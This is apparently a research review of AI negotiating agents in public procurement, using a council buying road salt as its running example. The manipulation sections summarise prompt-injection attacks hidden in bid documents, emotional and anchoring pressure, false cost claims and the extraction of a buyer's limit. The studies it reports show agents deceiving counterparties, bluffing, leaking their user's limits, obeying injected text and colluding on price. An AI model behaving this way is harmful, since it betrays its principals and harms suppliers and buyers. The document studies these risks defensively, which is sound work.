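*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) reports on an international competition in which more elaborate instructions were associated with different results. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations, including some over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Agents whose prompts stressed warmth claimed more value overall because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points in the rental and job negotiations that ended in agreement. Agents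 with dominant prompts got better terms when they reached a deal but deadlocked more often. In the rental and job negotiations, the agent that earned the most points had been prompted to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it started.

These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The rankings also counted how satisfied the other agent was, and no negotiation affected a later one. The trade-off is still plausible for a council. A deadlock would do more harm to a council that needs salt next week than to one filling its depot in July, so the same prompt may not suit both purchases.

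Knowing what the other side wants helps an agent only if it uses that knowledge to bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of what the other wanted. A skilled seller would use the list to make trades, such as a free service plan for a higher price. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities early on, but they made concessions without asking for enough in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's fall is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

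Final prices followed the first price proposed much more closely than how much each side cared about price. Making the agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer didn't help. Among informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The main experiment used a Qwen model on both sides, so the sellers' generosity could partly reflect the soft bargaining that Liang and Xu found in Qwen, but Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model.

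### Training an agent to bargain

A developer can also train a model to bargain by reinforcement learning, in which the model negotiates many times and adjusts toward whatever scores higher. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small Qwen model this way to act as the buyer. The model's score was its buyer share if it reached a deal, zero if the negotiation failed, and −1 if it made an offer above budget.

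The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers, then went so low that sellers walked away. After moderating its offers for a while, it became more aggressive again but kept about 90% of its deals. One test item had a list price of $70, and the buyer could spend up to $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and was soon offering its full $56. The trained model opened at $10, rose to $25, and bought the item for $30.

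Against a seller running on the untrained Qwen model, the trained buyer got 84% of the surplus in completed deals, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 got 44%. The trained buyer had practised against that same seller model, so its results against GPT-5.4 as the seller, which it had never met, are a better test. Its average score there was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer, but it closed only 75% of deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. The paper also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's share in completed deals, which can't be right if 0.41 is also its average with failed deals counted as zero. The trained buyer is well ahead of GPT-5.4 whichever of the two the figure measures.

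On these figures, the trained buyer remains the better choice for salt, despite its extra failures, unless each failed negotiation costs the council more than about 34 to 55 a tonne on top of the missed saving. The range reflects the two readings of the paper's score. A failure in July would probably cost much less, but one during a cold snap with an empty depot could cost more.

Bergemann and colleagues found the same tension when they trained two small Qwen models. Training the models to copy a stronger model's negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they made fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lost some of the gain in surplus, because the score didn't distinguish well enough between a sensible refusal and a missed opportunity.

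Suppliers can use this training too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that faced three buyers with a limited number of messages. When it made a deal, the seller captured about 7% of the gap between its cost and the list price early in training and about 68% by the end. *Learning to Sell* (2026) extends the method to several products and buyers, and its small trained seller matched or beat general models with over a trillion parameters. A supplier that sells to hundreds of councils could spread the training cost across them, which a single council buying salt could not do.

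### Is the strongest model enough?

A council has some reason to buy the strongest model available. Stronger models made far fewer loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's experiment, Opus beat Haiku as both buyer and seller, and o3 led Bergemann and colleagues' tournament in both roles. A council that chose a weak model to save on fees would probably lose more than it saved on any sizeable order.

How much a council saves by upgrading its agent depends on the supplier's agent. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share from 42% to 52%, which would save about 4 a tonne on salt. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the same upgrade raised it from 35% to 38% and would save only about 1 a tonne. Switching the buyer from GPT-5.2 to Qwen3-Max against that GPT-5.2 seller would save more than 8 a tonne, even though both are their vendors' strongest models. General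 ability seems to protect an agent from gross errors, but it is a poor guide to the price the agent will get, as the small trained buyer's lead over GPT-5.4 also suggests. Councils would learn more by testing each candidate as a buyer, on the kinds of purchases they make, against several sellers.

The results of such tests will date quickly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since these experiments, and an update could change how a vendor's models bargain without any announcement. Budget breaches were already becoming rare in stronger models. In Liu and colleagues' main test of buyers, GPT-5.4 never offered more than its budget when it reasoned at length, while the untrained Qwen model exceeded its budget in about 10% of negotiations. The influence of opening prices looks more durable, since it also appears in people. The advantage of a stronger agent over a weaker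 one from the same vendor also looks more durable, since it appeared with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### What public contracts add

Most of these experiments measure the outcome only in money, but a council often scores bids on quality as well. If delivery time counts for 30% of the score, an agent that gets the price down by 4 a tonne but accepts delivery in three days instead of one may have made the bid worse. The car negotiations are the closest match, and the agents in them were bad at trading one term against another. A public buyer's agent would also have to value each term according to the published criteria and could not promise the supplier anything the tender rules don't allow.

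Published rules also change who knows what. In Liang and Xu's game, the buyer's demand was secret and the seller's costs were known. A public tender comes close to reversing this, because the council publishes how much it needs and by when, while the supplier's costs stay private. The supplier's agent can infer from a delivery date of 1 December that the council will have little patience in late November. It can also take its opening price from past award notices. A council will therefore probably get a smaller share than buyers did in private experiments, at least where there is only one supplier.

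The duty to treat suppliers alike also limits the council's tactics. Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success as a seller partly to price discrimination, in which it conceded different amounts to buyers depending on how firmly they resisted. A public buyer's agent could hardly do the same to suppliers.

In most of these experiments, both sides got nothing if the negotiation failed, and neither could turn to anyone else. A council still has to grit its roads if talks fail, which weakens its position, but it may have a second qualified supplier. If that supplier has offered 75 a tonne, the council has no reason to pay the first supplier more, however well its agent bargains. A price of 75 is lower than any in the table's columns for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro as sellers, so one competing offer could be worth more to the council than the best choice of model.

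## How can a supplier's agent manipulate the buyer's agent?

A supplier's agent can influence the buyer's agent through the first price it names, the emotions it expresses, the claims it makes, the documents it submits, the market news it passes on and the questions it asks. All of this reaches the buyer's agent as text, alongside the council's instructions. The buyer's agent is trained to give those instructions more weight than the supplier's messages, but it may not always do so. It also usually can't check whether a message is true. These methods have worked on some models in simulations, although the target was often a seller's or a consumer's agent. Nobody has publicly documented a case in a real public tender.

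### The opening offer

Anchoring is the tendency of the first number in a negotiation to pull the final price toward it. If the supplier opens at 95 a tonne, 85 looks like a concession, whatever the salt costs to supply. Language models probably learn this tendency from human writing, where counteroffers usually stay fairly close to the previous offer.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that final prices followed the opening proposal even in negotiations between frontier models, with or without randomness in their replies. Prices also clustered at 50 and other multiples of 5, which suggests that the models chose familiar numbers instead of calculating a price. In the simulated camera market of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), sellers that opened at $550 generally got higher prices than sellers that opened at $520. Prices were lower still when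 the buyer made the first offer. A council's agent can rarely do this in a tender, because suppliers bid first.

A supplier's agent can also gain an advantage by sending its proposal first. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation in which customers' agents buy from restaurants and contractors, the agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers more than the other models, took the first proposal in 60% of contractor purchases and the third in only 13%. A sealed-bid deadline removes this advantage, because the buyer opens all the bids together. But an agent that talks to three suppliers in parallel could favour the fastest one, much as Brazil's auctions favoured the fastest robot.

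### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why emotional messages affect software even if neither side feels anything. A model that has learned to predict human writing has learned which replies tend to follow anger or distress, so an emotional message shifts its reply.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of pressure on the small Qwen buyer they had trained to bargain. They instructed one seller to plead desperately for a higher price, one to insult and threaten the buyer, and one to refuse nearly every offer. They measured the buyer share in completed deals, which is 0 if the buyer pays its whole budget and 1 if it pays only the seller's cost. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 and gives the matching salt price in brackets.

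| Seller's manner | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.839 (66.50) | 0.438 (82.50) |
| Begging | 0.699 (72.00) | 0.419 (83.20) |
| Insulting | 0.501 (80.00) | 0.139 (94.40) |
| Unyielding | 0.133 (94.70) | 0.016 (99.40) |

Against a seller that begged, the trained buyer scored 0.699 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.419, a difference that would save a council about 11 a tonne. Liu and colleagues write that the trained buyer captured more than twice as much as the strongest general model, but their figures give about 1.7 times as much. They blame the general models' excessive sympathy, but this explains little of the gap, since GPT-5.4 did almost as badly when the seller didn't beg. Insults lowered its score far more than begging did. A seller that refused to yield took nearly everything from both buyers, although flat refusal is closer to hard bargaining than to manipulation.

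The trained buyer had met none of these hostile sellers during training, so its bargaining practice carried over to unfamiliar kinds of pressure. But its share of the surplus still fell by 14 percentage points when sellers begged, compared with 2 points for GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 had a smaller share to lose. This kind of training seems useful for giving a buyer a stronger starting position and helping it keep some of that lead. The results don't show that it protects against forged documents or hidden instructions, because the sellers never tried them.

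### Evolved emotional tactics

*EvoEmo* searched for the best sequence of emotions rather than using a fixed mood. Before each message, the software gave the buyer's agent one of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or neutrality, by adding a line to its prompt. A table of probabilities determined which state came next. The search started with random tables, tested them in negotiations, and kept those that saved the most money in the fewest rounds. It then combined and randomly altered these tables to make the next set.

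The negotiations covered 20 items from online classified ads, priced from $50 to $5,000, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 in all nine buyer-seller pairings. After one generation, buyers saved 11.4% of the seller's opening price and reached a deal in 90% of negotiations. After five generations, they saved 41.7% and always reached a deal, and five more generations brought no further savings.

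In every pairing, buyers using evolved sequences of emotions did better than buyers with no emotional instructions or a single fixed emotion. As sellers, GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek to sadness and fear. Gemini was the most resistant to fixed emotions but still did worse against the evolved sequences.

*EvoEmo* measures how a buyer's agent can manipulate sellers, whereas a council would fear manipulation by a supplier. A supplier could probably use the same search to find tactics against a buyer's agent, since the same models play both roles. Long and colleagues also tested each tactic against the opponents on which it had evolved, so a supplier might need to know which model the council uses, or to practise on it, as monthly call-offs would allow to some extent.

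### False claims about costs and rival buyers

A supplier's agent might claim that the supplier's costs are 85 a tonne when they are 60, or that another council wants the last of the stock. The buyer's agent can't see the supplier's accounts or its other customers. A model trained to be cooperative may also tend to believe such claims.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured the honesty of AI sellers and the credulity of AI buyers. Five models bargained with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice, soap and table salt. In one condition, the seller had both sides' price limits, while the buyer had only its own limit and a range containing the seller's. Another model then rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. Sellers averaged between 1.04 and 1.25 for honesty, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. Buyers averaged between 2.25 and 2.58 for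 credulity, slightly above the middle of the scale. In one negotiation, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

Yet the sellers gained nothing from lying. The buyers took 58% to 70% of the surplus, depending on the model. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit made opening offers beyond it in about two-thirds of negotiations, whereas informed agents opened less aggressively and conceded more. For example, a council's agent that doesn't know the supplier's costs are 60 might open at 50, which a better-informed agent would consider pointless. These uninformed offers helped the buyers more than lying helped the sellers, because they anchored the negotiation at a low price.

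That may not last once suppliers train their agents. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own profit, it got better deals and became less honest.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, June 2026) compared six models across six tasks and 13,590 scenarios. In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to how highly each said it valued them, so an agent could get more by overstating. The researchers counted an overstatement of more than 10% as a lie. In the sales task, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and the score was the share of misleading or false answers. Both tasks measure willingness to mislead, but not whether a buyer's agent would have believed the seller or paid more.

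The models' rankings on one task were almost unrelated to their rankings on another. The average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 means the same order on every task and 0 means no relationship. A council therefore can't assume that a model that was honest in one test will be honest in a negotiation.

The main influence on lying also differed between tasks. In bargaining, a penalty for misstatement had the largest effect, 0.250 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.112 for the wording of the instructions. The highest penalty, which made lying unprofitable, almost eliminated it in the five models that reason before answering, but hardly changed it in Llama 3.3, the only model that doesn't. In the sales task, product defects had the largest effect, 0.087 compared with 0.026 for wording. This is a problem for buyers, because the models misled most when the truth would have lost the sale.

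*Magentic Marketplace* measured whether false claims affected purchases. Some businesses added invented awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors to their descriptions, and the researchers counted the payments they received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Fake credentials and popularity claims brought in extra payments from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and from a small Qwen model. The nearest equivalent to this manipulation in a tender would be a false safety certificate.

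### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection, someone puts text in material an AI agent will read, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. The text might be invisible to people, such as white text on a white page, or visible but deep in a long annex. The technique works because the council's instructions and the supplier's words reach the model in the same form. Some entrants in the negotiation competition described earlier used it.

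*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested this attack in simulated consumer negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. The injected text told the agent to reveal personal information or accept an offer that needed its user's approval. Seventeen open models complied in 5% to 57% of these negotiations. On average, no other tactic worked better, including false deadlines and invented legal limits, though nine of the 17 models were more vulnerable to a different tactic. The models used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so these rates may overstate the risk with stronger systems. In *Magentic Marketplace*, injections often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 again resisted.

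The closest test to a public tender concerns applications for municipal aid. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) built but never deployed an assistant that summarised applications and checked them against the rules of three real aid schemes. Across four models, attacks planted in the applications succeeded 15.8% of the time with no defences and 2.3% with all defences combined. But the combined defences also reduced the share of honest applications the assistant processed correctly, from 80.5% to 59%.

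Attacks in plain view, in ordinary free-text fields, succeeded in 12.5% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for those in hidden text or metadata. A search for hidden white text would therefore miss the more successful kind of attack.

Some attacks contained no instruction. The applicant's official form gave one income, an attachment gave a lower one, and the assistant sometimes put the lower figure in its summary. A filter that cut the success rate of one type of instruction attack from 38% to 2% left the rate for these attacks at 8%. There were only 100 attempts in each group, and Cisneros-González and colleagues consider 8% an upper estimate. In a salt tender, a bid could similarly promise delivery in three days in the official schedule and in one day in the covering letter, and the council's agent might score it on the one-day promise.

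### False market data

A supplier could also influence how the buyer's agent assesses the market. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, September 2026) tested a similar manipulation on a rival seller's pricing agent, not a buyer's agent. Two or three simulated firms set prices for 300 rounds, and one firm altered what a competitor's agent read, for example by adding a sentence about stagnating conditions and weakening demand. The sentence didn't tell the agent what to charge, and actual demand never changed.

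They measured the effect with a profit index on which 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the profit the firms would make if they set prices jointly. The gloomy sentence lowered the index from +0.61 to −1.88 with GPT-4o, far below the competitive level, and from +0.72 to −0.41 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Neutral sentences in the same place had much smaller effects. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. When the researchers deleted the commentary before GPT-4o read it, the index recovered to +0.08. A simple rule-based agent was unaffected because it didn't read the commentary.

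As with emotion, the model has probably learned from human writing that price cuts usually follow weak demand. The sentence lowered prices, but a supplier to the council would want to raise them and could mention a national salt shortage in its bid. Lee and Park did not test whether that makes a buyer's agent offer more. The risk is greatest if the agent sets its own target price from whatever it has read, and smaller if an official sets the target from past contracts.

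### Drawing out the council's limit

A supplier's agent can sometimes learn the buyer's limit just by asking for it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests an agent that is selling a used car for $15,000 and must not reveal that its owner would accept $12,000. The buyer first asks for the lowest price it would take. The agent has that number in its instructions, and training for helpfulness encourages direct answers. In Liu's simulations, the 17 models revealed their user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it, as the untrained Qwen buyer did by making an opening offer close to its full budget.

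Suppose the council and the salt supplier don't know each other's limits and are heading for 80 a tonne, an even split of the surplus. The supplier's agent asks what budget the council has approved, supposedly to plan deliveries, and the council's agent replies that it can't go above 100. The supplier now has no reason to accept 80. Its agent turns down 88 and then 94, asks for 100 and waits. The council needs the salt and 100 is within its agent's instructions, so the agent accepts. The buyer share falls from 50% to zero, and 200 tonnes cost 20,000 instead of 16,000. The program that blocks prices above 100 allows the deal, and the supplier will still know the council's limit next month.

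Liu modelled this worst case with a scripted opponent that, once it learned the other side's limit, offered exactly that and never moved. A careful rule-based agent normally kept 0.70 of the achievable surplus, but it kept none when it added one sentence stating its limit. The script guarantees that result, so it shows the loss from a leak against an opponent that fully exploits it. Against such an opponent, a 2% chance of a leak would cost the council an average of 0.40 a tonne, and an 80% chance would cost it 16.

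Current language models take less advantage of knowing the buyer's limit. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the shares correspond to salt prices of 79 to 84 when neither side knew the other's limit, and of 72 to 77 when only the seller knew both limits. Knowing the buyer's limit made the sellers worse off. But a supplier could instead use a few lines of ordinary code to hold the price once the limit is known, which is all that Liu's opponent did.

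Other disclosures can also cost the buyer money. The scripted opponent conceded at most half the surplus to an agent that revealed a deadline or a lack of alternatives. If the council's agent mentioned that the depot would be empty by Friday, a supplier that followed the same script would never go below 80. The simplest protection is an offer of 75 from a second supplier, which works even if the first supplier knows the council's limit.

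### What has happened in real tenders

Hidden instructions have appeared in other documents that institutions read. Mintz (2026) reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding instructions in white text in a petition to stop the court's AI tools from challenging it. Thomson Reuters describes a similar filing in Connecticut by someone without a lawyer. *PhantomLint* (2025) found hidden instructions in CVs, research papers and theses, and almost all of those in CVs told the model to recommend the candidate.

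The best-documented procurement case so far involved false text but no attack on an AI agent. In 2025 a Polish construction firm, Exdrog, made the lowest bid for a road maintenance contract, at 15.5 million zloty (€3.66 million). Required to justify the low price, it submitted 280 pages of explanations. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that, according to the national appeal chamber, these contained false information generated by AI. Competitors said this included nonexistent tax rulings. The chamber ordered the roads authority to exclude the bid but called the error an oversight. Exdrog's chief executive disputed that the ruling mentioned AI.

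AI models have begun to read real bids, which suppliers could try to exploit. US Special Operations Command has given notice that AI may summarise proposals and identify their strengths and weaknesses, while officials make the final judgements, according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* A losing bidder for a US Army contract worth about $450 million alleges that the Army relied on AI that invented weaknesses in its proposal. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office had already rejected the firm's protest. The allegation concerns the software's own mistakes, and nobody has accused the winner of manipulating it.

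Few authorities are likely to check bids for text aimed at a model, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such text is rare. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) treats it as a threat to public grant programmes but does not test any attacks.

### When the public buyer applies the pressure

A council's agent could also mislead suppliers, and some of the strongest results are about manipulation by buyers. *EvoEmo* optimised the pressure that buyers put on sellers. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen buyer that told a seller it could go no higher than $30 when its budget was $56. Nobody had instructed it to bluff, but its training score didn't penalise bluffing. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, buyers that knew the seller's limit were about as dishonest as sellers that knew the buyer's.

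A council's agent might invent a rival bid of 65, and a firm with costs of 60 would cut its price to beat a competitor that doesn't exist. Small suppliers would be the most exposed to this, particularly those with a cheap agent or a single salesperson answering messages. People in private business might call it a bluff, but a public buyer's duties to bidders leave much less room for it, and the agent's messages would be on record if a losing bidder challenged the award.

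The lowest price would not always save money either. A salt firm that agrees to 58 under pressure loses 2 on every tonne, so it may deliver late, ask for a price rise after signing or stop bidding. If enough small firms stop bidding, the council loses the competing offers that protect it best.

Explicitly instructing an agent not to manipulate may prevent some of this. In the sales task run by Zaman and colleagues, all six models complied with such an instruction. But compliance in one task is a poor guide to behaviour in another, and a council that rewards its agent only for low prices is training it towards manipulation.

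## Do competing suppliers' agents keep prices high without an agreement?

In simulations, suppliers' agents often keep prices high without communicating, particularly when two or three of them compete repeatedly and can see each other's past prices. Nobody has shown that they do so in public tenders. Most of the experiments model shops that sell to many customers, and the best field evidence comes from petrol stations.

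### Why a supplier might choose not to undercut

Suppose several salt suppliers, each with costs of 60 a tonne, have been bidding 90 a tonne every month. The council buys 200 tonnes a month, so the winner earns 30 on each tonne, or 6,000. A supplier that bids 89.90 this month is certain to win, but its rivals will see the award price and bid close to 60 from then on. Each supplier has to weigh the whole profit from one month against a share of the profit in every later month.

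Let π be the monthly profit of 6,000 and n the number of suppliers. If they all bid 90 and the council draws lots between equal bids, each earns π/n a month on average. With a discount factor of δ, that stream of profit is worth

π/n + δ × π/n + δ² × π/n + … = π / (n × (1 − δ))

Undercutting earns almost π once and nothing afterwards. Holding the price is at least as good if π / (n × (1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to

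δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The high price holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.5 with two suppliers, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five. Five suppliers must be more patient because each earns only 1,200 a month at the high price and could earn five months' worth at once by undercutting the others. The threat of a price war is credible because once everyone bids 60, no supplier can gain by bidding anything else.

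The condition is the same for a price of 70 as for a price of 90, because the profit cancels out. Bidding 60 every month is stable too. The theory therefore identifies markets where a high price could last, but it doesn't predict whether suppliers will reach one. Suppliers that don't communicate need some signal to follow, such as the last award price, or a supplier that bids 90 and loses for several months until the others do the same.

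Frequent tenders help suppliers' agents keep prices high because an agent that undercuts the others is punished sooner. If a supplier values profit a year away at 80% of profit today, it values profit from the next tender at about 98% when tenders are monthly, 80% when they are annual and 41% when they come every four years. With four-year contracts, even two suppliers couldn't sustain a high price, but with monthly tenders, dozens could meet the condition for sustaining one. Experiments with people find that collusion gets harder as sellers are added, so reaching a high price must be harder than keeping it.

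Visible prices help suppliers keep prices high because a supplier can only punish a cut that it notices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the condition to cuts that rivals detect with probability ρ. For two salt suppliers, it becomes δ ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ). The threshold is 0.5 if rivals always notice a cut, but rises to 0.8 if they notice only one in four. A supplier that loses a tender and never learns the winning price might attribute the loss to the draw. Public award notices show the winning price, so the supplier can tell whether a rival undercut it.

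### Q-learning agents that learned to price high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied this question with algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had two Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, where the agents could not communicate. Each agent chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and each unit cost 1 to make. Most customers bought the cheaper product, but some still bought the more expensive one. In such a market, the competitive price is above cost. Here it was 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92.

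An agent's situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. After each round, the agent updated one estimate, using a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95.

The agents often tried prices at random at first, then did so less and less. They ended up with about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made.

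To find out why neither agent undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and both prices went back up over the next few rounds. They interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, which is what the theory requires. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of agents and saw the same pattern. The rival cut its price by an average of 0.30, from about 1.78, and 98% of pairs returned to their earlier prices, taking 4.7 rounds on average.

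### Objections to the Q-learning results

Q-learning is slow. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for 2 million rounds. At one salt tender a month, that would take more than 160,000 years. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, which is still more than 4,000 years of monthly tenders.

High prices learned in simulation usually seem to fall when agents meet new opponents, which weakens the usual reply that a firm would train its agent in a simulation first. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) defends this approach on the ground that practising against copies of itself gives an agent strategies that work against many opponents. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained agents with ones they had not trained with and switched off further learning, prices fell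 from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Calvano and colleagues saw something similar with learning left on, and their agents needed tens of thousands of rounds to recover part of the lost profit. Eschenbaum and colleagues, whose work Lopes de Moraes and De Losso build on, kept prices high after a change of partner, but only when each agent remembered only its own last price.

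The results also depend on the set-up. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes one experiment in which profits fell when the agents could choose from more finely spaced prices, and another in which a faster learner exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller takes the whole sale. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded one of these algorithms, UCB, had ended at competitive prices. Q-learning also may not matter much commercially, since *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found no evidence that it is widespread in pricing.

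A deeper objection is that the agents may have stopped experimenting too early. An agent whose early estimates happened to favour high prices might never discover that undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found good evidence for this. When they forced an agent to raise its price, which a cartel would have no reason to punish, the rival responded with the same temporary price cut in 960 of 1,024 pairs. They also calculated that the most profitable departure from the high price, which could involve several moves, would have raised the agent's profit by 17.5% on average.

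A price cut lasting one round lost money in 92% of those pairs, which gives some support to the punishment explanation. Frick likewise found that punishments made such cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations. But a supplier can undercut for longer than one round, so calculating the most profitable departure is a more demanding test, and the high prices failed it. The council pays the same for salt under either explanation, but the explanation affects what could happen next. If prices are high only because the agents failed to experiment, a new supplier with a better-optimised agent could profit by undercutting them, whereas a real threat of punishment would discourage it.

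### Language models reach high prices faster

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent read the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents' instructions were to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or price wars. The agents weren't given the demand formula or told that the rival was software.

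Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. Agents told that pricing below a competitor usually sells more charged about 1.69 on average, 15% above the competitive price. Agents whose instructions instead repeated the goal of making a profit charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to monopoly profits. A salt supplier could write either instruction without intending to collude.

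The agents rarely mentioned price wars in their notes, and when they did, they nearly always warned against them. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with one of the warnings and let it set its price again. The warnings raised prices by 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. Actual retaliation was mild. Under the instructions that produced the higher prices, a rival's cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 in the agent's next price. Worry about price wars may therefore do more than actual price wars to keep prices up.

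In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. GPT-5.2 also priced above the competitive level, charging 1.79 on average, which is 22% higher.

### Differences between sellers

Real suppliers won't all run the same agent with the same goals and data. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the same market. They ran each arrangement ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and treated prices as settled once they had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents a factor of 0.

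Keppo and colleagues measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so the table gives the markup over both 1.47 and the competitive price for the actual number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers | Rounds until settled |
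|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 10% | 141 |
| One sees rival's past prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% | 7% | 151 |
| Large model and small model | 1.78 | 21% | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and fixed Q-learning agent | 1.51 | 2% | 2% | Never |
| Language model and Q-learning agent still learning | 1.58 | 8% | 8% | Never |
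| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | Never |

Unequal patience more than halved the markup. In a typical run, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the impatient one at 1.60. In theory, an agent that values only current profit can't sustain collusion, but part of the remaining markup doesn't depend on collusion. When products differ, a seller whose rival charges more earns the most by raising its own price a little, even if it considers only the current round. A salt tender doesn't create this incentive, because the higher bidder sells nothing.

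Unequal access to data had an even larger effect. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept charging about 1.60 and did not follow when its rival raised prices. The better-informed agent detected this and settled at 1.55, just below the other agent's price.

Model size made almost no difference to the final price. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually followed it, although this took more than twice as long. A council therefore shouldn't expect lower prices just because one supplier can only afford a weaker model.

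Three agents charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price in this market when there are three products. Language models tend to produce round numbers, so the match may be partly a coincidence. With four or five agents, prices were much lower but still above the competitive level. The figure for five agents understates what buyers paid, because prices never settled and Keppo and colleagues recorded only the lowest price in the final round.

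They also reran the two-seller experiments with GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Unequal patience reduced this only to 36% and unequal data to 42%. The direction was the same as before, but the prices that remained were higher than anything two DeepSeek agents had charged. (An instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down much further, a possible safeguard discussed later.)

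### Mixed vendors and different set-ups

Two studies from October 2026 make these patterns look less dependable. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee scored the sellers' profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level.

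Four copies of Claude scored 0.79, four of Gemini 0.72 and four of DeepSeek 0.24. Four copies of GPT scored −0.15. Their prices drifted to 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away, so their low score was not the result of competition.

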